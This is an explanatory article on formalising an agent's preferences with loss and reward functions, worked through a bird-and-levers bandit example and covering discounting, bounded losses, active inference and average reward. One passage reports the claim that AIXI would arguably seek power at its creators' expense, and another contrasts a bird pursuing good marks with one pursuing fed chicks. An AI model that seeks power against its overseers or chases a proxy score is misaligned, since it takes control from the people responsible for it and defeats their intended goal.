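# Loss and reward functions over observations as a way to formalise an agent's preferences

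## Agents, actions, observations and policies

In the theory of artificial agents, a loss function assigns a number to what an agent observes, with higher numbers for worse observations. A reward function assigns higher numbers to better observations. Researchers use these functions to express what an agent wants in a form they can calculate with. The agent acts and observes the result, and the function scores the observation. The agent aims to minimise its expected total loss over time, or to maximise its expected total reward. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning good behaviour by trial and error, mostly uses this formulation, as does a fair amount of theoretical work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them.

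Scoring an agent's observations first requires specifying what the agent can do, what it can observe, and how its actions affect what it observes next.

### The loop of action and observation

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent picks an action from one finite set and then receives an observation from another. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates this with a bird that steps on one of three levers, after which a feeder either drops some seeds or does not. Lever 1 yields seeds with probability 0.9, lever 2 with probability 0.5 and lever 3 with probability 0.3. The actions are the three levers, and the observations are "seeds" and "no seeds".

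Problems like this are called bandit problems. The name comes from the slot machine, called a "bandit" because it takes the player's money (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). A gambler facing several machines with different payout rates has to try them to find out which pays best, and every try on a poor machine costs money. The bird is in the same position because it doesn't know the three probabilities.

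The observation is the only information the bird gets about the world. The bird does not see the mechanism behind the levers or how full the feeder is. In richer settings, the observation can leave out much of the world. In Murphy's example, an agent finding its way through a maze sees a door, but the same view could come from several places, and each place may require a different move.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a modelling choice, and it need not be the surface of the bird's body. If the action is the decision to step on lever 1, then the bird's legs belong to the environment, along with the lever and the feeder. Control theorists describe the same loop but call the agent a "controller" and the environment a "plant", and they speak of costs where reinforcement learning researchers speak of rewards.

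The loop may stop after some number of steps or run forever. Many training setups divide it into episodes, such as repeated games of Go, each with a fresh start. Gelb assumes that the loop never stops, arguing that this better suits an agent acting in the open world.

### Histories, environments and policies

A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Before the first step, the history is empty. Each step adds one of three levers and one of two outcomes, so the bird has six possible histories after one step, 36 after two, and more than 60 million after ten.

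An *environment* is a rule giving the probability of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. The usual notation is μ(o | h, a), the probability of observation o after history h and action a. For the bird,

μ(seeds | h, lever 1) = 0.9, μ(seeds | h, lever 2) = 0.5, μ(seeds | h, lever 3) = 0.3,

and h makes no difference, because these levers have no memory. The definition allows for levers that do. Gelb describes one that gives seeds for certain unless it was the last lever the bird used, in which case the chance drops to 0.5. A bird with two such levers would eat at every step by alternating between them, and only about half the time by staying put. No single probability per lever could describe that arrangement.

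Textbooks more often describe an environment by its *states*, and assume that the next state depends only on the present state and the latest action. This is the Markov assumption, and a process that satisfies it is a Markov decision process if the agent can see the state. In principle the assumption loses no generality, as Murphy notes, because the state can include the whole past. In practice, however, a history keeps getting longer, so an agent whose states are histories never visits the same state twice and has to find some other similarity between past and present to learn from.

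The probabilities in μ can be interpreted in two ways. The feeder may really work by chance, or it may be deterministic, with the 0.9 expressing somebody's ignorance of how it works inside. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, allows both interpretations and mixtures of them, and the arithmetic is the same in each case.

A *policy* is the agent's side of the loop: a rule giving the probability of each next action, given the history. The notation is π(a | h). "Always step on lever 3" is a policy, though a poor one, and it ignores the history altogether. A more interesting policy, also from Gelb, has the bird flip a coin at the start to choose between lever 1 and lever 2. From then on the bird keeps a record of how often each lever has paid. Two thirds of the time it steps on the lever with the best record, breaking ties at random, and otherwise it picks any of the three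 at random. (To make the rule complete, let a lever the bird has never tried count as having paid 0 per cent of the time.)

This list of ingredients has no separate entry for learning because the policy already includes it. A bird that learns has a policy that gives different probabilities after different histories, as the record-keeping bird's policy does from its second step on. The bird can learn without knowing μ, by responding to what μ produces.

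There are far too many policies to try one by one, even counting only those with no randomness. Over two steps, such a policy specifies a lever for the empty history and for each of the six histories of length one, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Over three steps, there are 3⁴³, or roughly 3 × 10²⁰.

### How a policy and an environment fix the probability of every history

How likely is the bird with the coin to begin with "lever 1, no seeds"? The policy supplies the chance that it steps on lever 1, which is 0.5. The environment supplies the chance that lever 1 then gives nothing, which is 0.1. The product is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The other one-step histories work the same way:

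| First step | From the policy | From the environment | Probability of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1, seeds | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Lever 1, no seeds | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Lever 2, seeds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lever 2, no seeds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lever 3, seeds | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Lever 3, no seeds | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The probability of a longer history is a product of more factors. Suppose the first step was "lever 1, seeds". Lever 1 now has the best record, so the bird goes back to it two thirds of the time. In the remaining third it chooses at random, which adds another 1/9 to the probability of lever 1, for a total of 2/3 + 1/9 = 7/9. The probability that the bird gets seeds from lever 1 twice in a row is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 × 7/9 × 0.9 = 0.315.

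In general, let hₜ stand for the history before step t, aₜ for the action at that step and oₜ for the observation that follows. The probability of a whole history is then a product with two factors for each step:

P(a₀, o₀, …, aₙ, oₙ) = π(a₀ | h₀) · μ(o₀ | h₀, a₀) · … · π(aₙ | hₙ) · μ(oₙ | hₙ, aₙ)

A single infinite history usually has probability zero, like any particular infinite sequence of coin tosses, so calculations use the first n steps and then let n grow.

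The bird controls only the π factors. By choosing a policy, it chooses a probability distribution over histories from those the environment makes possible. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) bases its whole treatment on this, defining a goal as a preference among distributions over histories, without reference to the environment. In a given environment, one policy is better than another if it leads to the preferred distribution for all history lengths from some point onwards. Differences between policies therefore cannot matter if they never affect what happens. For example, two birds that never touch lever 3, and differ only in what they would do after touching it, are equally successful under any such goal.

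### Expected value

Once every history has a probability, we can average any number that depends on the history. To get its *expected value*, we multiply its value for each history by that history's probability and add up the results. For example, the number of times the feeder releases seeds in the first step is either 1 or 0. Its expected value is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7 for the bird with the coin, 0.9 for a bird that always steps on lever 1, and 0.3 for a bird that always steps on lever 3. Each is the average we would see if the same bird, with the same policy, started over many times.

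At the second step, the record-keeping bird's expected value falls to about 0.656. The new rule sometimes sends the bird to lever 3, which the coin never did, and a one-step record gives too little information to make up for the loss. Later, as the record becomes reliable and lever 1 ranks first in it, the bird's expected value climbs towards 0.789 per step. It stays below 0.9 because the bird still chooses at random a third of the time. A bird that keeps flipping its coin for ever has a steady expected value of 0.7 per step, so which bird does better depends on how much the early steps count relative to the later ones, which is not specified in the set-up so far.

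Murphy describes choosing the policy with the best expected value as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle. If a history's value is just the number of payouts in it, an agent following this rule is indifferent between one certain payout and a one-in-ten chance of ten payouts, because both have the same expected value, whereas a hungry bird might well prefer one to the other.

### Where the scoring of observations comes from

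The *reward hypothesis* is the claim that such numbers can capture what an agent wants. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed it in 2004, though *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits it to both Sutton and Michael Littman. According to the hypothesis, we can understand any goal or purpose as an attempt to make the expected value of one quantity as high as possible, namely "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and a scalar is a single number.

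Bowling and colleagues note that if the reward hypothesis is true, and intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy described it, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. They also point out that the word "received" in the hypothesis is ambiguous. The reward might be part of the agent's observation, or something the agent can work out from it, in which case the goal is the agent's own, as when a bird simply likes seeds. Or an outside observer might supply the reward as an additional signal based on somebody else's goal, as when a trainer marks the bird's performance according to what the trainer wants.

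Hutter had already made reward part of what the agent perceives in AIXI, his attempt to define an ideally intelligent agent mathematically. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) split each input to the agent into a regular part and a "credit"; in the 2003 version these became an observation and a reward. Hutter models the agent and environment as two computers joined by a pair of tapes, each computer writing on the tape that the other reads. Without the reward, the two are symmetrical and their labels could be swapped. Hutter says he breaks the symmetry because humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to set the standard of good and bad for the agent rather than have the agent set it for them.

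Gelb's introduction uses losses rather than rewards, which prepares the reader for infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. Gelb treats the two conventions as interchangeable in her companion essay, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, where she writes that the agent's goal is to "minimize its loss (or maximize its reward)". As the podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it, infra-Bayesianism modifies Bayesian decision theory for cases where the true environment may lie outside every hypothesis the agent can consider. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges its options by the worst case in the set. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) compare such agents with conventional ones in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case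 Robustness*. Writing preferences as losses does not depend on this framework, and works equally well for a bird in a single known environment.

Hutter's percepts and Gelb's losses differ in where the number comes from. In Hutter's loop, it arrives from outside as part of the input, whereas in Gelb's only "seeds" or "no seeds" arrives, and the loss function, which is part of the description of the agent's preferences, maps that to 0 or 1. Hutter's version is easy to translate into Gelb's, because a function of the whole input can extract the reward from it. The distinction is even less clear in Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton's 2021 argument that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, points out that they describe the reward itself as "a special scalar observation".

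In all these versions, the score depends on what the agent observes, and the total score defines the agent's values. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan class the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas and urge researchers to notice what they rule out when they express a goal as a reward. For example, giving the bird a loss of 0 for seeds and 1 for no seeds leaves out any concern for whether its chicks eat while it is away from the nest, unless some sign of their eating reaches it. This omission is easy to miss because the loss looks like a harmless summary of a hungry animal.

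## Momentary loss: scoring one step

The *momentary loss*, written ℓ, is a number that measures how bad the latest step of a history is. For the hungry bird, it is 0 after seeds and 1 after no seeds, so it depends only on what the feeder did last. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* defines a loss function more generally, as a rule that assigns a real number to every finite history, so the momentary loss may depend on everything that has happened so far.

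### What the loss can depend on

In its narrowest form, the loss is a function ℓ(o) of the latest observation. This can represent the preferences of a bird that cares only about seeds, but not those of a bird that also dislikes the effort of pulling a stiff lever 1, because the observation "seeds" is the same whichever lever produced it.

A function ℓ(a, o) of the latest action and observation can include the effort. Suppose an empty feeder adds 0.5 to the loss and each step on lever 1 adds 0.25. The expected loss of one step is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.30 on lever 1, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on lever 2, and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on lever 3, so the bird does best on lever 2. No function ℓ(o) of the observation alone can make lever 2 the single best choice. Under any ℓ(o), the expected loss is linear in the probability of seeds, which is 0.9 on lever 1, 0.5 on lever 2, and 0.3 on lever 3. The lowest expected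 loss is therefore on lever 1 or lever 3, unless all three levers tie.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* mostly uses losses of the form ℓ(a, o). This form comes from game theory, where the agent's move and the opponent's move together determine the result of each round.

Suppose the bird dislikes using the same lever twice in a row and, for simplicity, that every lever always delivers a reward. After lever 1, the bird would rather use lever 2 than lever 1 again, so ℓ(a, o) must be lower for lever 2. After lever 2, it would rather use lever 1, so ℓ(a, o) must also be lower for lever 1, which is a contradiction. A function ℓ(h, a, o) of the whole history can represent this preference by equalling 1 if the latest lever is the same as the one before and 0 otherwise.

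Researchers call a loss or reward *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step. Rewards for many everyday instructions also depend on earlier steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. Another robot earns a reward for serving food only if it has washed its hands and done nothing since to dirty them. A learning agent that treats such rewards as Markov will behave suboptimally.

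Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give another reason to score histories. An agent that cares about the state of the world but sees only part of it has to infer the rest from everything it has observed. Their survey also covers "knowledge-seeking" agents, which score a step by how much it reduces their uncertainty about which environment they are in. A knowledge-seeking bird would value seeds from lever 1 highly on the first try and hardly at all on the thousandth.

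A score that depends on the whole history can express a great deal. Bowling and colleagues point out that if a utility function u rates histories, we can define the reward for each step as the resulting change in u. The rewards then add up to the utility of the history. But the agent may need to remember its whole past to compute them.

### Writing the loss into the observation

There is a way to turn a loss that depends on the history into one that depends only on the latest step. It works for any loss with finitely many possible values. Replace each observation o with a pair (o, v), where v is the loss for that step. The new environment produces o with the same probability as before and attaches v = ℓ(h, a, o). The new loss function just reads off the second entry:

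ℓ′(o, v) = v

The bird that dislikes repetition now has four possible observations instead of two, because seeds and no seeds can each be marked with a 0 or a 1. The set of observations has to stay finite, so the loss can take only finitely many values.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this trick to argue that ℓ(a, o) is already quite general, but the trick moves the dependence on the past from the loss into the environment. Unlike the original levers, the marked ones have memory, because the mark depends on which lever the bird used last, so the problem is no longer a bandit problem. The essay proves that an agent can learn any class of bandit environments, meaning that its regret (its shortfall against the best policy) goes to zero as it becomes more patient. That theorem covers the original levers but not the marked ones, which need a more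 general result.

The other change is that the agent now sees its own score. A bird that doesn't know the scoring rule learns something from each score, whereas one that knows the rule and remembers its past could already work the score out. The scores also become part of the history, so the bird's policy can respond to them.

An alternative is to show the agent the relevant part of its past instead of the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* does this with an automaton, a simple device that moves between finitely many positions as each step comes in. For the coffee robot, the position records whether a request is waiting or the robot has just met one. The robot can track the position itself, because the position is a fixed function of its history. The reward then depends only on the latest step, and the robot can tell in advance whether bringing coffee will earn anything,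 which it could not learn from a score that arrives after the delivery.

### Scores from the agent and scores from a designer

Bowling and colleagues call a goal *subjective* if the agent can work out the score from its own observations, as the hungry bird can. They call a goal *objective* if it belongs to a designer, who has a separate stream of observations and may see more than the agent.

Suppose a trainer has a camera at the nest, and gives the bird a loss of 0 when the chicks have eaten and 1 when they have not. Two birds with identical records of levers and seeds may then get different marks, so no function of those records can reproduce the trainer's score. If the trainer delivers the mark as part of the observation, a loss that reads it off will do, just as in the encoding trick. This time, however, the mark gives the bird information that it could not have worked out. (A designer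 can also keep a score that the agent never perceives, which is a different case again.)

A bird that wants good marks and a bird that wants its chicks fed will behave alike only as long as good marks and fed chicks go together. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a related reason for moving beyond supplied rewards. They write that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it. Their generalised AIXI maximises a utility function over histories, which a user could specify, and its observations need not include a reward. The function still depends only on the agent's actions and observations, so a trainer who wanted the chicks fed would have to find a pattern in the bird's own history that indicates they were fed.

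### What the size of the numbers means

With only two outcomes, any loss that is lower for seeds than for no seeds makes lever 1 the best choice. With three outcomes, the exact losses can affect which lever is best. Suppose the feeder gives many seeds, few seeds or none, with losses of 0, m and 1. Lever 2 gives many seeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise none, and a new lever 4 always gives few seeds. The expected loss is 0.5 on lever 2 and m on lever 4. The bird should therefore choose lever 4 if m is 0.3 and lever 2 if m is 0.7, even though both values of m rank the three outcomes in the same order.

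Momentary losses are *cardinal*, which means that the differences between them matter as well as their order. Numbers that express only an order are *ordinal*. We can measure m by offering the bird gambles. Suppose a gamble gives many seeds with probability p and none otherwise, and the bird is indifferent between this gamble and a few seeds for certain. The gamble has an expected loss of 1 − p, so m = 1 − p. A bird that is indifferent at p = 0.6 has m = 0.4. Bowling and colleagues require, as one condition of rational preferences, that such a break-even point always exists.

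They also show how to express the strength of a preference without using numbers. Suppose we want to know whether an agent prefers A to B by as much as it prefers C to D. In terms of losses, the question is whether

ℓ(B) − ℓ(A) = ℓ(D) − ℓ(C)

which we can rearrange as

½ℓ(A) + ½ℓ(D) = ½ℓ(B) + ½ℓ(C)

Each side is now the expected loss of a coin flip, so the two preferences are equally strong if the agent is indifferent between a coin flip for A or D and a coin flip for B or C. For the bird, let A be few seeds, B none, C many and D few. The first coin gives few seeds whichever way it lands, and the second gives many or none. A bird that is indifferent between levers 4 and 2 therefore gains as much by going from none to few as from few to many. Biased coins can show other ratios between the strengths of two preferences. The bird with m = 0.4 gains one and a half times as much by going from none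 to few as from few to many.

Strength in this sense describes which gambles the bird will accept. It need not correspond to how intensely the bird feels anything.

### Why losses are bounded

Definitions usually keep ℓ between 0 and 1. With three levers and two observations, a loss ℓ(a, o) that depends only on the latest step takes at most six values, so it is bounded even without this restriction. But the number of possible histories is unlimited, so a loss that depends on the history can grow without bound.

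*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* requires bounded losses to avoid cases like the St Petersburg problem, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays 2 ducats if heads comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 ducat to the expected payout (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the expected payout is infinite. A gambler who goes by expected value should pay any entry fee, even though half of all games pay just 2 ducats.

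Lever 2 can replace the coin. Suppose the bird steps on it until seeds come, and the loss on that last step is 2ⁿ, where n is the number of empty steps before it. A run of exactly n empty steps has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so each possible n adds ½ to the expected loss, and the sum is infinite. Discounting later steps at a fixed rate would not solve the problem in general, because the expected loss would still be infinite if the loss grew like n factorial. Expected loss then can't be used to choose between policies, since a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of entering this game has the same infinite expected loss as one that enters it at once.

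An agent like AIXI cannot avoid this problem by staying away from such games. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers agents that give some probability to every computable environment, meaning every one that a computer program could simulate. A utility function rates the infinite sequence of the agent's observations. Suppose this utility has no upper bound, and a program can confirm from the beginnings of sequences that it exceeds any level we name. Then the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or infinite. If the utility is unbounded in both directions, its expected value is undefined. The corresponding result for losses is that a total loss with no upper bound has an undefined or infinite expected value, whatever the agent does.

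The proof shows that utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink. The agent assigns less and less probability to environments further down a list of programs, but each probability has a computable lower bound. De Blanc constructs a series of environments whose utilities grow as fast as the largest output among the first n programs on a list, and no computable function grows fast enough to bound them from above. For infinitely many of these environments, the probability times the utility is at least 1, so the sum does not converge. These environments produce the same observations whatever the agent does, so the problem affects every policy.

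De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, as a bird does if it has only a few hypotheses about its levers. The utility could be uncomputable or depend on something other than observations. De Blanc thinks the reliance on observations is perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about one's perception of family and friends rather than about the people themselves. The simplest solution is to bound the utility, which guarantees a finite expected value. But a bound also restricts the agent's preferences, because no outcome can be much worse than one whose loss is already close to 1.

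Even a bounded score can leave an agent without a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent with an action that gives a reward only the first time the agent takes it. The reward at step t is 1 − 1/t, with no penalty for delay, so the agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it never acts. To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, they require the utility function to be *continuous*, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utilities. The example breaks this requirement. If the agent first acts at step one million, its history is the same for the first 999,999 steps as if it never acted, yet its utility is almost 1 instead of 0.

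### Scoring against a preferred distribution

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, expresses preferences as a probability distribution P* that gives higher probability to the observations an agent prefers. We can turn this into a momentary loss by setting

ℓ(o) = −log P*(o)

*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) calls the negative log probability of an observation its *surprise*. If P* assigns probability 0.9 to seeds and 0.1 to no seeds, the losses are about 0.11 and 2.30 (using natural logarithms). If the probability of no seeds is 0.001, its loss is about 6.91, and at probability zero the loss is infinite. The formula therefore has no upper bound, although the losses are all finite if P* gives a nonzero probability to every observation in a finite set.

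In one sense this is only a change of notation, as Sajid and colleagues acknowledge, because we can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preferred distribution, up to a constant. But they distinguish between maximising reward and matching a distribution. An agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time on the best outcome, whereas an agent that matches a distribution tries to get each outcome as often as P* prescribes. The usual measure of mismatch is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If Q(o) is the probability of observation o under the agent's plan, the divergence is the sum of Q(o) log(Q(o)/P*(o)) over all observations, and it is zero when Q and P* are the same. For a bird whose P* gives seeds 0.6 and no seeds 0.4, the two approaches give:

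| Lever | Probability of seeds | Expected value of −log P*(o) | Divergence from P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

The bird that minimises its expected loss chooses lever 1, and the bird that minimises the divergence chooses lever 2. No function ℓ(o) can make lever 2 the single best choice, so the divergence is not the expected value of any such loss. The divergence depends on how likely each observation was, as well as on which one occurred. Active inference agents minimise a quantity that combines this divergence with a term that is lower for actions that yield information.

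How sharply P* favours the best outcome can matter too. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. "Hard" goals put nearly all the probability on one square, while "soft" goals spread it according to distance. Some agents also had a separate target for each time step, so their score depended on the length of the history as well as their position. Each kind had ten agents, and each agent had 200 attempts.

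With a target for each step, all the agents with hard goals succeeded from the eighth attempt on, while those with soft goals still failed occasionally. With a single fixed target, the agents with soft goals were at the final square 15 per cent of the time and those with hard goals 14.2 per cent, too small a difference to mean much with so few agents. However, the agents with step-by-step targets learned less about how moves worked in the rest of the grid.

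In active inference, reward can be treated as part of what the agent observes. Torresan and colleagues note that each observation can be a pair of an ordinary observation and a reward, as in the encoding trick. The agent need not have any preference about the reward. Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn P* from experience, so that the agents come to prefer the outcomes they usually get. In reinforcement learning terms, such an agent may settle into behaviour that minimises its reward.

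## Total loss: adding up the steps

A momentary loss scores a single step, but the bird will use the levers many times, and a policy that does well at first may do badly later. The *total loss* of a history is the sum of its momentary losses, with less weight given to later steps.

### The formula

Let ℓₜ be the momentary loss at step t. The total loss of a history h is

L_γ(h) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ ℓₜ = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …)

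The *discount factor* γ is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9, the steps have weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, each nine tenths of the one before.

Gelb's introduction originally gave this formula with ℓ(oₜ), a loss that depends only on the latest observation. A reader asked about this in the comments, because Gelb had earlier defined the momentary loss on whole histories. The reply confirmed that this version covered only a special case and that the loss should depend on the history up to step t.

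If every momentary loss is at most 1, so is the total loss. To see this, let S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying by γ gives γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is S without its leading 1. So γS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − γ). If every ℓₜ is at most 1, the discounted sum is at most 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ) gives a total loss of at most 1.

The weights add up to 1, so the total loss is a weighted average of the momentary losses. A bird that always steps on lever 1 has an expected loss of 0.1 at every step, so its expected total loss is also 0.1, whatever γ is. The discount factor matters when the expected loss changes over time, as it does for the record-keeping bird, which does worse than the coin-flipping bird at the second step but better in the long run. If γ is 0.3 or less, the coin-flipping bird has the lower expected total loss, because the record-keeper's bad second step outweighs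 its later gains. If γ is close enough to 1, the record-keeper has the lower expected total loss.

The total loss takes both its extreme values in an environment that Hutter describes, called heaven and hell. The agent can go left or right. If its first action is left, it is in heaven for ever, with a loss of 0 at every step. If its first action is right, it is in hell for ever, with a loss of 1 at every step. The total loss is 0 in heaven, and in hell it is

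(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 − γ) · 1/(1 − γ) = 1

A policy that goes right with probability p at the first step has an expected total loss of p. The best policies go left at the first step with probability 1, and their later actions don't affect the total.

### How the discount factor decides a preference

Suppose the bird must go hungry either at step 0 or at both steps 2 and 3, and eats at every other step. The total loss is 1 − γ if it goes hungry at step 0, and (1 − γ)(γ² + γ³) if it goes hungry later. At γ = 0.7 these totals are 0.30 and about 0.25, so the bird should eat now and go hungry twice later. At γ = 0.8 they are 0.20 and about 0.23, so it should go hungry now. The option with the lower total loss changes at γ ≈ 0.755, where γ² + γ³ = 1, even though the momentary losses stay the same.

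*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a similar example, in which an agent chooses between two loops that it can repeat forever. The agent settles for the "printer loop" if γ is below about 0.803.

The *effective horizon* measures how far ahead a discounted agent looks. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the total weight remains. With a constant γ, the steps after the first k have a fraction γᵏ of the total weight, so the effective horizon is the smallest k for which γᵏ ≤ ε.

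| γ | Steps needed for half the weight (ε = 0.5) | Steps needed for 95 per cent (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 299 |

Any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, observes that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The horizon also limits how much an agent should explore. For any fixed γ, an agent that acts optimally on its beliefs about a bandit problem can still end up choosing an inferior lever forever. A bird might always choose lever 2 because the seeds it would lose by testing lever 1 further count for more than the distant gains.

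### Whether the discount factor belongs to the goal

The discount factor represents the agent's impatience and keeps the total loss finite over infinitely many steps. Without it, always using lever 1 and always using lever 3 would both have an infinite expected loss, even though lever 3 is seven times worse at every step.

Discounting future losses is reasonable for a bird that could die at any step. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that we can read 1 − γ as the probability of dying at each step, for an agent that doesn't care what happens after its death. The bird is then still alive at step t with probability γᵗ, so its expected sum of undiscounted losses over its lifetime equals the discounted sum over an endless life. If γ is 0.95, the bird lives for 20 steps on average.

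A designer who has no such reason for impatience must still choose some γ below 1 to keep the sum finite, and that choice can make the agent better off not doing the task. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), which describes discounting as "a kind of mathematical hack", gives the example of an agent that starts at position 0 on a line and has its goal at position 5. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and there are no costs after that. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the total cost is 15 for reaching the goal and infinite for staying. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is about 11.4 for reaching the goal but only 10 for staying, so the agent does better by staying at 0. Reaching the goal has the lower total only when γ exceeds about 0.916.

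Researchers often choose the discount factor γ for reasons unrelated to the goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that γ should ideally come from the task. For example, an agent that gets its only reward at the end of a maze has no reason to hurry unless later rewards count for less. But agents that use neural networks generally learn more stably with a lower γ, so researchers lower it even when the task involves no discounting.

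In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue that discounting is the wrong way to define the goal of a *continuing task*, one that never divides into episodes, such as controlling the temperature in a data centre. Textbooks usually call a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose a separate action for every state. In a large environment, the agent cannot store a separate choice for each state, so it has to approximate and can represent only some policies. One of these may do better in some states and another in others, with none best in every state. Naik and colleagues conclude that the problem then has no well-defined solution. They propose maximising the average reward per step instead, because it gives every policy a single number.

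The total loss L_γ also gives every policy a single number, its expected value from the empty history onwards, so this part of the objection doesn't apply to it. Naik and colleagues consider scoring policies from the start in this way, but think it gives too much importance to the early part of an endless life, in situations that may never recur. They also consider weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The expected reward is then the same at every future step, so any weights on the steps that add up to 1 give the average reward, and γ has no effect on which policy is best. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, treats the discount factor as part of the algorithm rather than part of the problem.

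The choice of γ can still change what the agent does, even when γ is supposed to affect only the method. In an example from the 2019 paper, going left earns 1 immediately and going right earns 2 after five steps. Common algorithms choose left if γ is small and right if it is large.

The case against discounting is strong for the data centre, where being a degree too warm is as bad next year as today. It is weaker for a bird that may starve this week and so has good reason to care more about the next few steps. Bowling and colleagues also derive a discounted sum from axioms about preferences, and in their account γ can be part of the goal.

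### Average loss and the limit as γ approaches 1

The *average loss* of a history is the limit of (ℓ₀ + … + ℓₙ₋₁)/n as n grows, if that limit exists. As γ approaches 1, the weights in L_γ spread over more steps, and the total loss usually approaches this average. The 2024 paper by Naik and colleagues illustrates this with rewards. An agent goes round a cycle of three states and earns 3 on each lap, an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.8, its discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, is 1.23, 0.98 or 0.79, depending on where it starts. At γ = 0.99, the values are 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99.

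*Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) states that, for any bounded sequence of losses, if either the average loss or L_γ has a limit, then both do, and the limits are equal. It is also possible that neither has a limit. In one of the paper's examples, the loss is 0 from step k! to step 2k! − 1, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and 1 at all other steps. The average over the first n steps keeps swinging between ½ and 1 as n grows, and L_γ between ¾ and 1 as γ approaches 1. A bird with one lever that always gives a reward and one that never does could produce this sequence by choosing when to press each. These swings cannot happen if the environment has finitely many states and the policy depends only on the current one.

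Hutter studies a different limit, in which the weights stay the same and the agent grows older. At each age k, he takes the weighted average of all future rewards. The weights need not be geometric, as long as they never increase and have a finite sum. If this weighted average converges as k grows, and the long-run average reward also converges, then their limits are equal in every environment. One can converge without the other. If a bird gets seeds at every other step, its long-run average reward is ½, but with γ = 0.9 the weighted average of its future rewards alternates between about 0.526 and 0.474.

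With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent becomes more farsighted as it ages. At age k, half of the remaining weight falls on the next k steps. Hutter finds this appealing because no one has to choose a time scale in advance, and he suggests that people aged k years seldom plan further than the next k years.

Average loss also has a drawback, because no finite number of early steps affects it. A bird that starves for a million steps and then uses lever 1 forever has an average loss of 0.1, the same as a bird that uses lever 1 from the start. A total loss with γ just below 1 is still lower for the second bird. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy has the lowest total loss for every γ between some critical value and 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell-optimal*, and it also has the lowest average loss.

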